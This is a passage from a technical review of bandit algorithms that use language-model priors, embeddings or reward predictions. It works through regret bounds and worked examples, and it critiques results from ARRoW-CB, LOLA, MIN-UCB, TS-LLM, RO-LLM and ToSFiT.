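The agent counts the records as real data and chooses by a UCB rule. If it has chosen arm 1 t₁ times and arm 2 never, their scores in round t are

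arm 1: 0.5 + 2√( ln t / (n + t₁) )

arm 2: 0.25 + 2√( ln t / n )

The agent can't try arm 2 until that arm's bonus is at least 0.25. Since the agent gets no real data on arm 2, the only part of arm 2's score that changes is ln t, which grows slowly. With n = 1,000, the bonus reaches 0.25 when ln t is about 15.6, which takes about 6.1 million rounds. In general, the wait is at least about exp(Δ²n/16) rounds, and the regret is of order Δ·exp(Δ²n/16). Here the regret is about 1.5 million, because each round adds 0.25.

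The bound applies only if the agent runs for at least exp(Δ²n/16) rounds, but misleading records also increase losses in shorter campaigns. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent never tries arm 2 and loses 2,500, while the same UCB rule without the records would lose about 95. By exact calculation, about 390 misleading records are enough to keep the agent from trying arm 2 for 10,000 rounds. With only 100, it tries arm 2 after about 330 rounds.

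If the records had been right, the same agent would have had no regret over those 10,000 rounds. A safeguard has to work whether the records are right or wrong, with no information about which is true.

### Letting real rewards set the weight

ARRoW-CB, an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, protects against a bad prior by continually adjusting how much weight it gives the warm start. It uses costs (one minus the reward) and policies, which are rules that assign an arm to each context.

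In a small share ε of rounds, ARRoW-CB picks an arm at random, and otherwise it follows its current policy. It divides each observed cost by the probability with which it chose that arm, so that the few observations of a rarely chosen arm count for more. For each of several weights λ between 0 and 1, it then trains the policy that minimises

λ · (estimated cost on real rounds) + (1 − λ) · (cost on warm-start records)

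ARRoW-CB weights the real data against the warm start with a parameter λ, which ranges from 0 (warm start only) to 1 (real data only). For the next round, it uses the λ whose policies would have had the lowest estimated loss on the real rounds so far.

The random choices prevent the failure in the two-arm example. With ε = 0.0125, the value in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agent tries arm 2 about once in 160 rounds regardless of the records, or about 60 times in 10,000 rounds. If the records are right and arm 2 is worse, those trials reduce the total reward by about 16.

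The guarantee is that average regret is never much worse than for the same algorithm without the warm start. The difference grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. But exploring at random is itself less efficient than UCB. With ε proportional to T^(−1/3), the regret bound is of order T^(2/3), compared with √T for UCB. For 10,000 rounds these are 464 and 100, with constants dropped. (Zhang and colleagues print the exponent of ε as −2/3, but their own bound gives T^(2/3) only for −1/3.)

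ARRoW-CB was tested on 524 classification datasets, where it received only the loss for the class it chose. The warm-start labels were accurate in some tests and corrupted in others, for example by shifting every label to the next class. With eight candidate weights, ARRoW-CB was the only method that came first or close to first under every kind of corruption. It did worse with only the weights 0 and 1, so partly trusting the warm-start labels was useful.

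The method did worse than a policy trained only on the labels when those labels were accurate, because that policy didn't explore. When every label was wrong, it did worse than an agent that ignored them. The reported performance is somewhat optimistic because Zhang and colleagues picked each algorithm's learning rate after seeing which one gave the lowest cost. None of the labels came from a language model, whose mistakes may follow different patterns.

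### Why protection has a price

ARRoW-CB's losses at both extremes reflect a general limit. Cheung and Lyu (2024) proved in *Leveraging (Biased) Information* that no algorithm can both beat UCB when the earlier data are good and match it when they are bad, unless the bias of those data is bounded.

Good and bad data can look identical. Suppose the records in two shops both show an average reward of 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. The records are right in shop P, but in shop Q arm 2's true average is 0.6. An algorithm can tell the two shops apart only by trying arm 2, but it must try arm 2 rarely to benefit from the records in shop P.

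If the algorithm tries arm 2 five times on average over 10,000 rounds in shop P, its regret there is only 0.5. But five clicks or non-clicks are weak evidence about whether arm 2's click rate is 0.4 or 0.6. A standard information inequality then implies that, with a probability of at least 0.33, the algorithm chooses arm 1 in most rounds in shop Q, so its average regret there is at least 166. The usual asymptotic formula gives a good cold-start algorithm a regret of about 45 in either shop. More records or less noisy ones don't help, because the records are the same in both shops.

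Later work reached similar results for other problems. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) finds the same obstacle when the goal is to identify the best arm in as few trials as possible. Its algorithm, like Cheung and Lyu's, must be given a valid limit on the bias. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) studies a skier who can rent for 1 a day or buy for b, and has a forecast of the season's length. Any strategy whose extra cost is of order √b when the forecast is right must risk an extra cost of order b·log b when it is wrong. Ignoring constants, these extra costs are about 10 and 460 for b = 100.

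Algorithms designed for corrupted rewards don't avoid the problem either. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) describes bounds for contextual bandits that grow like C√T, where C is the total corruption and T is the number of rounds. In the two-arm example, 1,000 records each wrong by 0.5 give C = 500. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 50,000, twenty times the 2,500 that an agent would lose by choosing wrongly every time. Such methods typically assume that most of the data are clean. When most of the feedback in some contexts is adversarial, the agent can't recover the truth by combining it and needs audits, which are checks against a source it can trust. The shop can perform an audit by showing an advertisement to real customers.

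Distrusting arms that have few records does not help either. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) compares UCB with a cautious rule that picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound. The cautious rule depends entirely on the quality of the earlier data, and it fails when the best arm has the fewest records. UCB has the best possible worst-case regret in that setting, up to logarithmic factors.

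### Taking the lower of two scores

LOLA, short for LLM-Assisted Online Learning Algorithm, keeps one score that the language model can't affect. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, designed it to choose headlines for news articles. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on past headline tests by the publisher Upworthy, so that it predicts a click rate p for each headline. LOLA treats the prediction as m imaginary showings. After n real showings and k clicks, it computes two scores for the headline:

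U₁ = k/n + α√( ln t / n )

U₂ = (k + m·p)/(n + m) + α√( ln t / (n + m) )

It then shows the headline for which the smaller of U₁ and U₂ is highest. With m = 0 this is ordinary UCB.

Taking the smaller score guards against overestimates. Suppose the model predicts a 3% click rate for a headline whose true rate is 1%, and m is 1,000. The pooled average in U₂ takes 1,000 real showings to fall to 2%. U₁ doesn't include the prediction, so it falls much sooner, and LOLA then uses U₁.

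LOLA does not protect against underestimates. If the model's prediction for the best headline is too low, U₂ is low, while U₁ is high because the headline has few real showings. LOLA therefore uses the misleading U₂. In the two-arm example, it would leave arm 2 untried for as long as simple pooling does.

This can also happen at the values Ye and colleagues chose, m = 1,000 and α = 0.08. Suppose two headlines have true click rates of 2% and 1.5%, and the model predicts 1% for the better one and 1.5% for the other. If clicks arrive at their average rates, LOLA shows the worse headline about 7,700 times before it first shows the better one. The simulations allowed at most 1,000 showings per headline, or 2,000 for a pair, so LOLA would never show the better one.

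Ye and colleagues consider underestimates less risky because each test has one best headline and several worse ones, but underestimates are also harder to correct. An overestimated headline gets shown, so real clicks eventually correct the estimate even without U₁. An underestimated headline may never be shown enough for clicks to correct it. LOLA therefore speeds up the correction of overestimates but does not help correct underestimates.

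LOLA still did well on average when Ye and colleagues simulated clicks from Upworthy's recorded click rates, using headline tests they had kept out of training and tuning. With 50 showings per headline, it got 7.0% more clicks than UCB and about as many as simply trusting the model. With 1,000 showings, it got 2.2% more than UCB and 5.0% more than trusting the model.

Most of the gain over UCB came from the predictions rather than the second score. Compared with using U₂ alone, LOLA got 0.74% fewer clicks with 50 showings per headline and 0.47% more with 1,000. The safeguard lost clicks in the shorter runs, where there was little time to correct a prediction. Both effects are small partly because the model had learned from tens of thousands of headlines by the same publisher. The results are weak evidence about a model that guesses click rates for an unfamiliar shop.

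LOLA does not require a known limit on bias. Ye and colleagues chose m by trying several values on past headline tests. The chosen value works well on average for similar headlines but doesn't guarantee anything about a particular one, and they leave a formal guarantee to future work. They describe LOLA as asymptotically optimal, but that claim concerns an unlimited number of rounds, so a good headline could still go untried for a very long time.

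Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, also takes the smaller of two scores, but it adds an allowance for bias to the pooled one:

V · m / (n + m)

Here V is the assumed limit on the bias of the earlier data, and m is the number of earlier records. LOLA's rule amounts to setting V to zero. In the two-arm example, V would have to be at least 0.5, since arm 2's reward is 0.25 in the records but is really 0.75. With V that large, arm 2's pooled score starts above 0.75 and the agent tries that arm straight away.

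The allowance also determines how much a good prior can save. For a bad arm whose mean reward is g below the best arm's, MIN-UCB's regret bound falls by an amount of order

m · g · max(1 − ω/g, 0)²,  where ω = V + (recorded mean − true mean)

up to the point where no exploration cost is left. Suppose g is 0.2 and the records are exactly right. With V = 0.05, each record saves about 0.11. With V = 0.2 the records save nothing, even though they are perfect, because the designer can't rule out an error as large as the gap between the arms. The direction of an error matters too. If V is 0.05 and the records understate the bad arm by 0.05, the saving rises to 0.2 per record, and if they overstate it by 0.05, the saving falls to 0.05.

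A useful limit on the error in a language model's prior may be hard to obtain. With twenty arms and 10,000 rounds, this limit, V, must be well below about 0.045 to improve MIN-UCB's worst-case guarantee, ignoring constant factors. Hobor and colleagues found a gap of 22 percentage points between a typical estimate and a typical true answer on one health survey. Past advertisements can provide an approximate limit, but one that holds for 95% of advertisements still fails for some, possibly including the best one. If the designer has no idea how large the error could be, the only valid choice is an infinite V, which turns MIN-UCB into ordinary UCB.

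### Weighting predictions by recent errors

Pershin and colleagues tried to measure the language model's reliability during the task. Their agent adds new pseudo-observations in every round instead of relying only on a warm start. Before it sees the reward, it asks the language model to predict the reward of the arm it has chosen. It then compares this prediction with the real reward and adds the model's predictions for the other arms to LinUCB with weight

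w = λ·exp(−η·E)

E is a running average of the squared prediction error. After each round, the new E is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the latest squared error. Accurate predictions keep w close to its maximum, λ, and large errors push w towards zero. Pershin and colleagues call this calibration gating.

They tested it on the news task from the previous section, again with GPT-4o-mini and a single run of 100 rounds. The table compares the gated agent's cumulative regret with that of the three ungated agents.

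| Prompt | Weight of predictions | Regret after 50 rounds | After 75 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 0 | 17 | 22 | 32 |
| Task-specific | Constant, 0.1 | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| Task-specific | Gated, maximum 0.3 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Generic | Constant, 0.1 | 18 | 26 | 35 |

On these figures, gating removed the whole benefit of the better prompt. Pershin and colleagues blame a gate that was too strict, with η = 10, and say that the weight fell below 0.02 by the end. But they also report that E settled between 0.05 and 0.08, where the formula gives a weight of 0.13 to 0.18. E would have to reach 0.27 for the weight to fall to 0.02. If the reported errors are right, the gated agent gave the predictions more weight than the successful agent did. The larger weight may have caused the worse result, but chance is also a plausible explanation. The two agents differed by about seven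 clicks, and random guessing alone would make a single run vary by two or three.

The error measure also has a weakness. In this task, an article picked at random had a click rate of only about 8%. A model that predicted 8% for every article would have a mean squared error of about 0.07, within the range that Pershin and colleagues observed, so it would pass the gate even though it couldn't distinguish between articles.

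The gate also depends on the scale of the rewards. In the mushroom task, where rewards run from −35 to +5, one prediction that is wrong by 5 raises E from zero to 1.25, and with the same settings the weight would fall to about one in a million. That might have helped, since both ungated agents did worse there than an agent with no language model. However, Pershin and colleagues ran the gated agent only on the news data, not on the mushroom task, where the gate was most needed.

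A more serious limitation is that the agent can measure errors only on arms it plays. In the two-arm example, suppose the language model is right about arm 1 and badly underrates arm 2. While the agent plays arm 1, E stays at zero, and the agent keeps adding false observations of arm 2 at full weight.

### Do vanishing weights restore the guarantee?

Pershin and colleagues also consider weights that shrink with time, regardless of the model's accuracy. They argue that LinUCB returns to its standard regret bound however bad the predictions are, because the weight eventually vanishes. This doesn't follow, because the old pseudo-observations stay in the matrix A and keep the exploration bonus small.

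The two-arm example shows the problem. Each arm has its own LinUCB model with a single feature that always equals 1, and the exploration constant is 1, as in Pershin and colleagues' work. If the agent chooses arm 1 first, then without a language model, arm 1's score becomes 0.96 while arm 2's is 1, so the agent tries arm 2 in the second round and discovers that it is better.

Now suppose the language model predicts 0.25 for arm 2 in every round, with a weight that starts at about 0.3 and decays exponentially with a time constant of 50 rounds. These weights add up to about 15. Arm 2's estimate approaches 0.23 and its bonus falls to 0.25, so its score is about 0.49. Arm 1's score never falls below 0.5, so the agent never tries arm 2. It loses 0.25 in every round, long after new predictions have stopped carrying significant weight.

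The standard analysis of LinUCB uses an exploration constant that grows slowly with time, roughly like √(ln t), and is large enough to cover the prior error. With such a constant, the outcome depends on the total weight W of the pseudo-observations, since an unplayed arm's bonus is proportional to √( ln t / (1 + W) ):

- With exponential decay, W stays finite. The bonus eventually grows enough for the agent to try the arm, although the wait can be exponentially long, as in Zhang and colleagues' example.
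- With inverse decay, where the weight shrinks like 1/t, W grows like ln t. The bonus levels off, and the agent may never try the arm.
- With a constant weight, as in Pershin and colleagues' most successful agent, W grows in proportion to t and the bonus shrinks to zero.

Calibration gating alone falls in the same category as constant weights, because E need not grow. To get the standard guarantee, a designer must therefore either limit the total weight of the predictions for each arm and allow for their error in the exploration constant, or guarantee every arm some real trials, as ARRoW-CB does.

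### Running a language model beside a bandit

Online model selection uses no pseudo-observations. *Efficient Sequential Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) runs two complete decision-makers and chooses between them at random in each round. One is a language model that reads the context and names an action, which a separate program matches to the closest available action. The other is a classical contextual bandit, which starts with no data and learns from the result of every round, including those in which the language model chose. Because the bandit learns only from real results, false predictions can't reduce its exploration bonus for an arm.

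The designer can fix the language model's share of rounds in advance, for example by reducing it over time. Such a schedule limits the damage from a bad model but also removes a good one. Chen and colleagues mainly use a rule that responds to results. If policy i has probability p(i) of being chosen, the new probability p′(i) satisfies

1/p′(i) = 1/p(i) + η·(ℓ(i) − c)

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to one, and η sets how fast they change. The adjusted loss ℓ(i) is the loss divided by p(i) for the policy that made the choice, and zero for the other policy. Suppose each policy starts at 50%, η is 0.1, and the language model makes a choice with a loss of 1. Its adjusted loss is 2, and its probability falls to 47.5%. If the language model keeps failing, the bandit chooses in more and more of the rounds.

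In the experiments, combining the bandit with a language model worked better than using either alone. One task was to match a mention in a text to one of 311 concepts over 622,000 rounds. The average reward was 0.118 for the bandit alone and 0.124 for the largest language model alone, which had 780 million parameters. The combination reached at least 0.171, even with a model of 80 million parameters. On a task with more than 13,000 product tags, the combination reached 0.336, compared with 0.054 for the baselines.

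The language model probably helped both by making good choices and by giving the bandit early successes to learn from, since a bandit that starts without data and has thousands of actions rarely finds a correct one by chance. The combined system called the language model in only 6–14% of rounds on the first task and 1.5% on the second. These results are averages over five runs, and the models are very small by current standards. Chen and colleagues did not test the system with a deliberately misleading language model, so the evidence that it protects against a bad prior is less direct than for ARRoW-CB.

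When the language model is good, the main loss comes from the rounds reserved for the bandit. Chen and colleagues set a minimum of 20%, so in a campaign of 10,000 rounds the bandit would make at least about 2,000 choices, many of them before it had learned much. Adding candidates also increases the loss. Zhang and colleagues point out that the loss grows in proportion to the number of candidates with this kind of selection rule, but with the logarithm of that number in ARRoW-CB. ARRoW-CB can compare many weights on the same real data, while a selector that runs complete agents learns about each one mainly by letting it choose.

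## What changes if the language model supplies features or reward predictions?

Real data eventually outweigh a one-off warm start if the agent keeps trying every arm. Features and reward predictions enter every decision, so their errors don't fade in the same way. If the features can't express which advertisement is best, the agent may keep showing the wrong one no matter how many clicks it collects.

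### Text embeddings as features

Texts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes from them. *LLMs-augmented Contextual Bandit* (Baheri and Alm, 2023) was an early attempt to use embeddings as a bandit's context. GPT-3 turned short weather descriptions into embeddings, and a learned rule chose among four recommendations, such as going to the beach or carrying an umbrella. Its regret after 1,000 rounds was 52.2, compared with 58.6 for UCB and 65.3 for a linear contextual bandit.

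This evidence is weak. Each algorithm's reward and regret should add up to the reward of always choosing correctly, which should be nearly the same for all of them. But the sums range from 892 to 910, probably because the algorithms faced different mixes of weather, and the regrets differ by no more than the sums do. The agent also didn't track its uncertainty. It chose each action with a probability that rose with the action's estimated value.

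*On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such an agent needs to track its uncertainty. The researchers replaced the last layer of GPT-2, which normally predicts the next word, with a linear layer that predicts the reward of each action. The agent decided whether to publish online comments. The reward was 1 for publishing a harmless comment, −0.5 for publishing a toxic one, and 0.5 for withholding either kind. The researchers compared a greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, with four versions of Thompson sampling that used approximate posteriors. They ran each agent twenty times on each of four datasets, with 100 batches of 32 comments per run.

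Two of the Thompson sampling versions had lower regret than the greedy agent on all four datasets. The other two had lower regret on some datasets and about the same on the rest. The greedy agent's results also varied widely between runs, because in some runs it settled on the worse action.

In the largest dataset, 36% of the comments were toxic, so publishing everything earns 0.46 on average, slightly less than withholding everything. A greedy agent that can't yet tell toxic comments from the rest may therefore stop publishing, and it never learns whether the comments it withholds are toxic. Thompson sampling still publishes some comments while it is uncertain, so it keeps learning.

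The best version on every dataset put a normal distribution around the weights of the last layer only. Within one batch, this is exactly Bayesian linear regression on the language model's features, which uses the same kind of matrix as LinUCB. But Felicioni and colleagues retrained the whole network between batches, so evidence from earlier batches was based on features that had since changed. They note that an exact Bayesian update of the whole model is computationally infeasible. Freezing the language model and updating only the linear layer makes the update exact again. The standard guarantee then holds if the reward is linear in the frozen features.

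### When the reward is not linear

Suppose the only useful feature is how formal an advertisement sounds. The shop has three advertisements with formality −1, 0 and 1 and click rates 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. LinUCB, with one model for all three, uses the feature vector x = (1, formality). Its estimate is a straight line in formality, and its bonus, c·√(xᵀA⁻¹x), curves upwards, so their sum is higher at one of the ends than in the middle. The agent therefore never shows the best advertisement, whatever the size of the bonus, and averages 0.3 fewer clicks per round than it could.

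Many embedding models scale all embeddings to the same length. Doing so prevents this exact failure, because no vector then lies between two others, but it doesn't make the reward linear.

The usual measure of the mismatch, which *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) defines as uniform misspecification, is the smallest ε such that some linear function is within ε of the true reward everywhere. In the example, the best line is flat at 0.45 and misses each click rate by 0.15, so ε is 0.15. With d features and T rounds, the regret of algorithms designed for this setting is of order

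d√T + ε√d·T

apart from logarithms. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives the same expression as a lower bound for linear contextual bandits, so no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case. The term d√T is the ordinary cost of learning, and ε√d·T is the price of misspecification. With 16 features and an ε of 0.02, and with constants dropped, they are:

| Rounds | Learning, d√T | Misspecification, ε√d·T |
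|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 40,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,000 | 80,000 |

In a short campaign, the mismatch adds less regret than learning does. After 40,000 rounds, it accounts for most of the regret, and the bound on average regret per round levels off near 0.08 instead of falling to zero. This level is four times ε because the agent estimates the values of many arms from data on a few, and small errors in different directions can add up.

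Longer embeddings usually lower ε but raise d. With 768 numbers per text, a common length, the learning term is 76,800 after 10,000 rounds. An agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can't lose more than 10,000 over those rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing, even if the reward is perfectly linear. A linear bandit on full-length embeddings may still work well in practice.

A small mismatch can be harmless when the best arm is clearly better than the others. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) proves that regret can stay below a constant of order d²/Δ if the mismatch ε is at most of order Δ/√d, where d is the number of features and Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best. With 16 features and an ε of 0.02, Δ would have to be at least about 0.08, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the theorem's actual constants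 and ordinary values for the other quantities, ε would have to be around a thousandth of Δ. The theorem therefore shows that regret need not grow linearly, but it doesn't give designers a practical test.

The designer doesn't know ε, but earlier algorithms typically needed it as an input so that they could explore more cautiously when the mismatch was large. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* removes that requirement. Its bounds also depend on the average mismatch over the contexts and actions that occur, rather than the largest mismatch anywhere, which helps a shop whose embeddings misrepresent only a few unusual advertisements. The linear term remains, because adaptation can't supply information that the features leave out.

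### When embeddings are enough

If an embedding loses information that matters, the language model can instead read the text and judge each option itself. Berdica and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, an ordinary bandit works on numbers, including embeddings. In the second, the language model reads the history and picks an arm directly. In the third, a UCB rule picks an arm using the language model's predictions, either with LLMP-UCB or with a joint version that covers all arms in one prompt.

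They first used an artificial film recommendation task with six different reward functions. The table shows average cumulative regret over five runs.

| What determines the reward | LinUCB | Thompson sampling | Model picks arm | LLMP-UCB | Joint version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores extracted from text | 10.2 | 14.9 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 2.6 |
| A language model's judgement | 43.2 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
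| Linear function of numbers | 36.6 | 54.0 | 190.0 | 54.2 | 65.7 |
| Polynomial | 351.9 | 317.1 | 302.7 | 378.6 | 374.2 |
| Piecewise linear function | 181.6 | 152.8 | 346.6 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Sines and exponentials | 23.0 | 72.9 | 43.7 | 23.2 | 103.7 |

Berdica and colleagues conclude that language models have the advantage when the reward depends on the meaning of a text. The clearest support is the joint version's result of 2.6 on extracted scores, but LLMP-UCB did worse than LinUCB on the same task. When a language model's judgement set the reward, the best language-model agent beat LinUCB by 7.6, but both had standard deviations of about 7. A language model's scores may also be unusually easy for another language model to predict.

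When rewards depended only on numbers, an ordinary bandit was best or close to best in every reported case, even when the reward function was far from linear. On the piecewise linear reward, letting the language model pick the arm led to more regret than choosing at random, which had a regret of 297.2.

Berdica and colleagues then ran tests on real text. In Banking77, the agent reads a bank customer's message, picks one of 77 labels, and learns only whether the label was right. In the other datasets, the agent classifies questions by type, with either 6 or 50 labels. Bandits on embeddings often matched or beat agents built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, especially where the labels were close in meaning. The joint version did poorly with 77 similar labels but was competitive with 6.

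LLMP-UCB needs far more computation than LinUCB. If it asks the language model five times about each of 77 labels, it needs 385 answers for one message, whereas LinUCB needs one embedding and some matrix arithmetic. The joint version asks fewer questions, but each answer must include a score for every label, and this method was the slowest. Berdica and colleagues describe testing LinUCB at several embedding lengths as orders of magnitude cheaper than running a language-model agent.

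Those tests show the trade-off between d and ε. LinUCB learned quickly but stopped improving at a low accuracy when embeddings were cut to between 2 and 16 numbers, while with up to 768 numbers it learned more slowly but reached a higher accuracy. LinUCB keeps a separate model for each label, so on Banking77 it must learn about 59,000 coefficients from right-or-wrong feedback with the longest embeddings.

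Berdica and colleagues derive a two-step rule from these results. If the reward clearly depends on what a text means, beyond its similarity to other texts, they advise using a language model. If that isn't clear, they advise running LinUCB at several embedding lengths. If LinUCB's accuracy levels off near the language model's at a short or medium length, the language model isn't worth its cost.

The second step requires measuring the language model's accuracy, which means running the expensive agent at least once. The rule is also based on two language models that are small by current standards. A stronger model might judge the texts better, though stronger embeddings are available too. Berdica and colleagues call their first step a heuristic and leave open the problem of proving when embeddings are sufficient.

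### Predicting rewards afresh in each round

LLMP-UCB needs several answers per arm because it measures their spread. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two algorithms that need only one. Both put the history of features and rewards into the prompt and ask the language model to predict each arm's reward. Neither assumes a particular form for the reward function, so they avoid the explicit misspecification that LinUCB has when rewards are not linear. However, the language model now learns from the data in its prompt, so the update is no longer explicit.

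TS-LLM imitates Thompson sampling. It treats the language model's answer for each arm as a random draw and chooses the arm with the highest answer. The model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are. Sun and colleagues start with a high temperature, so that the agent explores, and lower it over time. In their 2025 preprint, they describe the random answers as an approximation of the posterior over rewards.

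Temperature is a poor substitute for that posterior. Suppose one advertisement has had 3 clicks in 10 showings and another has had 300 in 1,000. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviations are 0.13 and 0.014, so Thompson sampling's draws vary about nine times as much for the first advertisement. TS-LLM uses the same temperature for both. The model's answers may vary more when the history is short, but nothing ensures it. The schedule also lowers the temperature even if the agent hasn't tried every promising arm.

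RO-LLM sets the temperature to zero and leaves exploration to an explicit rule. It uses the language model as a regression oracle, meaning a component that predicts rewards and does nothing else. The rule comes from SquareCB, an algorithm that Foster and Rakhlin introduced in *Beyond UCB* (2020). If the oracle predicts that arm i pays g(i) less than the arm it rates highest, the agent chooses arm i with probability

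1 / (μ + γ·g(i))

and gives the remaining probability to the highest-rated arm. The constant μ is normally the number of arms, K, and a larger γ means less exploration. With four arms, γ = 100 and predicted shortfalls of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the three lower-rated arms get probabilities of 7%, 4% and 2%, and the favourite gets 87%.

RO-LLM always has some chance of trying an underrated arm. In the earlier two-arm example, where arm 2 looks 0.25 worse than arm 1 but is actually 0.25 better, RO-LLM with γ = 100 would try arm 2 about once in 27 rounds. Whether RO-LLM benefits depends on whether the language model raises its prediction for arm 2 after seeing the results.

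### Results against direct choice

Sun and colleagues tested both algorithms with GPT-3.5 Turbo on artificial problems with 16 arms, four features per arm, and four kinds of reward function. For comparison, they also had the language model pick arms directly, with and without the arms' features, using the best of 32 prompts from Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study of exploration. TS-LLM and RO-LLM both had lower regret than direct choice. When the reward was linear, LinUCB, which uses no language model, did better than RO-LLM and about as well as TS-LLM.

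TS-LLM clearly outperformed RO-LLM, although RO-LLM's results varied less between runs. Sun and colleagues suggest that the language model's randomness leads to good exploration. Another possible reason is that RO-LLM explored too much. They tried γ at 1, 5 and 10. If μ was 16, then even at γ = 10 an arm predicted to be worse by 0.5 would be chosen with probability 1/21, and fifteen such arms would take up 71% of the rounds. The size of this effect depends on the scale of the rewards, but the comparison may reflect how RO-LLM was tuned as much as the difference between the two methods of exploration.

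On real text, they tested only TS-LLM, using smaller versions of the two tasks on which Chen, Zhang and Zhu ran a language model alongside a bandit algorithm. TS-LLM and direct choice did about equally well when the arms were names of concepts, but TS-LLM did far better when the arms were product tags written as bare integers. Its lead on the tags was larger with 30 arms than with 10. TS-LLM also outperformed direct choice on the tags with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

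The integers carried no meaning, so the language model had no useful prior knowledge of the arms. The gain on that task therefore came from separating prediction from choice. Sun and colleagues didn't compare TS-LLM with a bandit on text embeddings, which needs less compute and did well in Berdica and colleagues' tests.

TS-LLM also has a version for dueling bandits, in which the agent picks two arms and learns only which one is preferred. The language model predicts how often each arm would beat 15 randomly drawn others, and the agent first picks the arm with the highest average. It then picks the arm with the highest predicted chance of beating the first. With 16 arms, this takes 256 predictions per round. The method did much better than random choice, the only alternative tested.

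### Why explicit exploration gives a route to a guarantee

A regret guarantee for TS-LLM would need an assumption like RAFA's, that a language model's random answers are draws from the posterior. The proof for SquareCB needs only the much weaker assumption that the oracle's predictions are accurate on average for the arms the agent plays.

The rule for choosing arms is built so that the expected regret in each round is at most about K/γ plus γ times the squared prediction error. If Reg stands for the total excess squared error over all T rounds, the regret is at most of order

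KT/γ + γ·Reg

Setting γ = √(KT/Reg) makes the two terms equal and gives a regret of order √(KT·Reg). Reg is the oracle's own regret, which is its total squared error minus that of the best function in some class. The proof assumes that this class contains the true reward function.

Suppose an oracle must learn which of 1,000 candidate functions is the true one. *Beyond UCB* shows that a suitable oracle keeps Reg below 2·ln(1,000), or about 14, however long it runs. With 20 arms and 10,000 rounds, the regret is of order 1,700. With 100 times as many rounds, this figure is only 10 times as large.

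No such bound on Reg is known for a language model that learns from its prompt. If its predictions stay wrong by 0.1, Reg grows by 0.01 per round and reaches 100 after 10,000 rounds. The regret bound is then about 4,500, and it grows in proportion to T. A persistent error therefore has the same effect as features that don't fit the reward, even though RO-LLM doesn't assume linearity.

Reg depends only on arms that the agent played, so a designer can observe all the relevant errors. If a simple regression run on the same rounds has a steadily lower total squared error than the language model, Reg is growing. Reg may still be large when the language model has the lower error, because both predictors may share a mistake.

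### Fine-tuning a model to propose the best candidate

All these algorithms score every arm in every round. Ordinary Thompson sampling, for example, draws a reward function from the posterior and then searches all the arms for its maximum. This is impossible when the arms are all possible texts or proteins, since there are 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences for a protein of 100 amino acids.

*Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) avoids that search with an algorithm called ToSFiT. Thompson sampling chooses each candidate with the posterior probability that it is the best. ToSFiT trains a language model to generate candidates with approximately those probabilities, so generating a candidate replaces the search.

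The beliefs about rewards are kept outside the language model, in a Gaussian process, which is a normal distribution over whole reward functions. ToSFiT's version is linear in a set of features, so ordinary formulas give the posterior mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x) of any candidate x. If the language model generates x with probability π(x), the training objective is

V(π) = Σ π(x) · [ m(x) + s(x)·√(−2 ln π(x)) ]

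The second term in the brackets is an exploration bonus. A candidate the model generates half of the time gets a bonus of 1.2 standard deviations, and one it generates once in a thousand gets 3.7. After each result, ToSFiT updates the Gaussian process exactly and then adjusts the language model's weights by a small step that raises V.

For T rounds, Menet and colleagues bound the Bayesian regret by

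√( C·H·G·T ) + E[ D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T ]

C is a constant that depends on the noise. H is the average entropy of the language model's choices, and G is the most that T observations could reveal about the rewards. With d linear features, G grows like d·log T. D_t is the gap between the highest possible V and the language model's V in round t.

An earlier bound for the exact version of this method grew with the square root of the number of candidates, which makes it useless for a space of 20¹⁰⁰ proteins. The new bound depends on H, which is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates, or about 300 for these proteins. It can therefore be meaningful in huge spaces, although with hundreds of features that may take a very large number of rounds.

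Like other bounds on Bayesian regret, this one assumes a correct prior and likelihood, here a Gaussian prior and normal noise. The experiments don't satisfy the assumption about the prior, since each has one fixed reward function. Menet and colleagues fit the scale of the prior to the data, then multiply it by four, a factor they chose on a toy task, so that the agent stays uncertain for longer. Related algorithms do have guarantees for fixed rewards if the prior is wide enough for the complexity of the reward function, but nothing shows that multiplying the scale by four makes this prior wide enough.

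The reward also has to be linear in the features. For a Gaussian process that is linear in d features, *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* reports the same penalty for misspecification as for linear bandits, ε√d·T. Two of the three test tasks fit this assumption closely, which a designer with real customers can't expect. In one, a language model answers a question about resetting a password, and the reward is the similarity between the embedding of its answer and that of a hidden reference answer. This similarity is linear in the full embedding once the embedding is scaled to length 1, and the agent sees the first 256 entries. In the other, the model writes code for a low-energy quantum circuit. The energy is a weighted sum of nine measurable quantities, and eight of them are among the agent's features.

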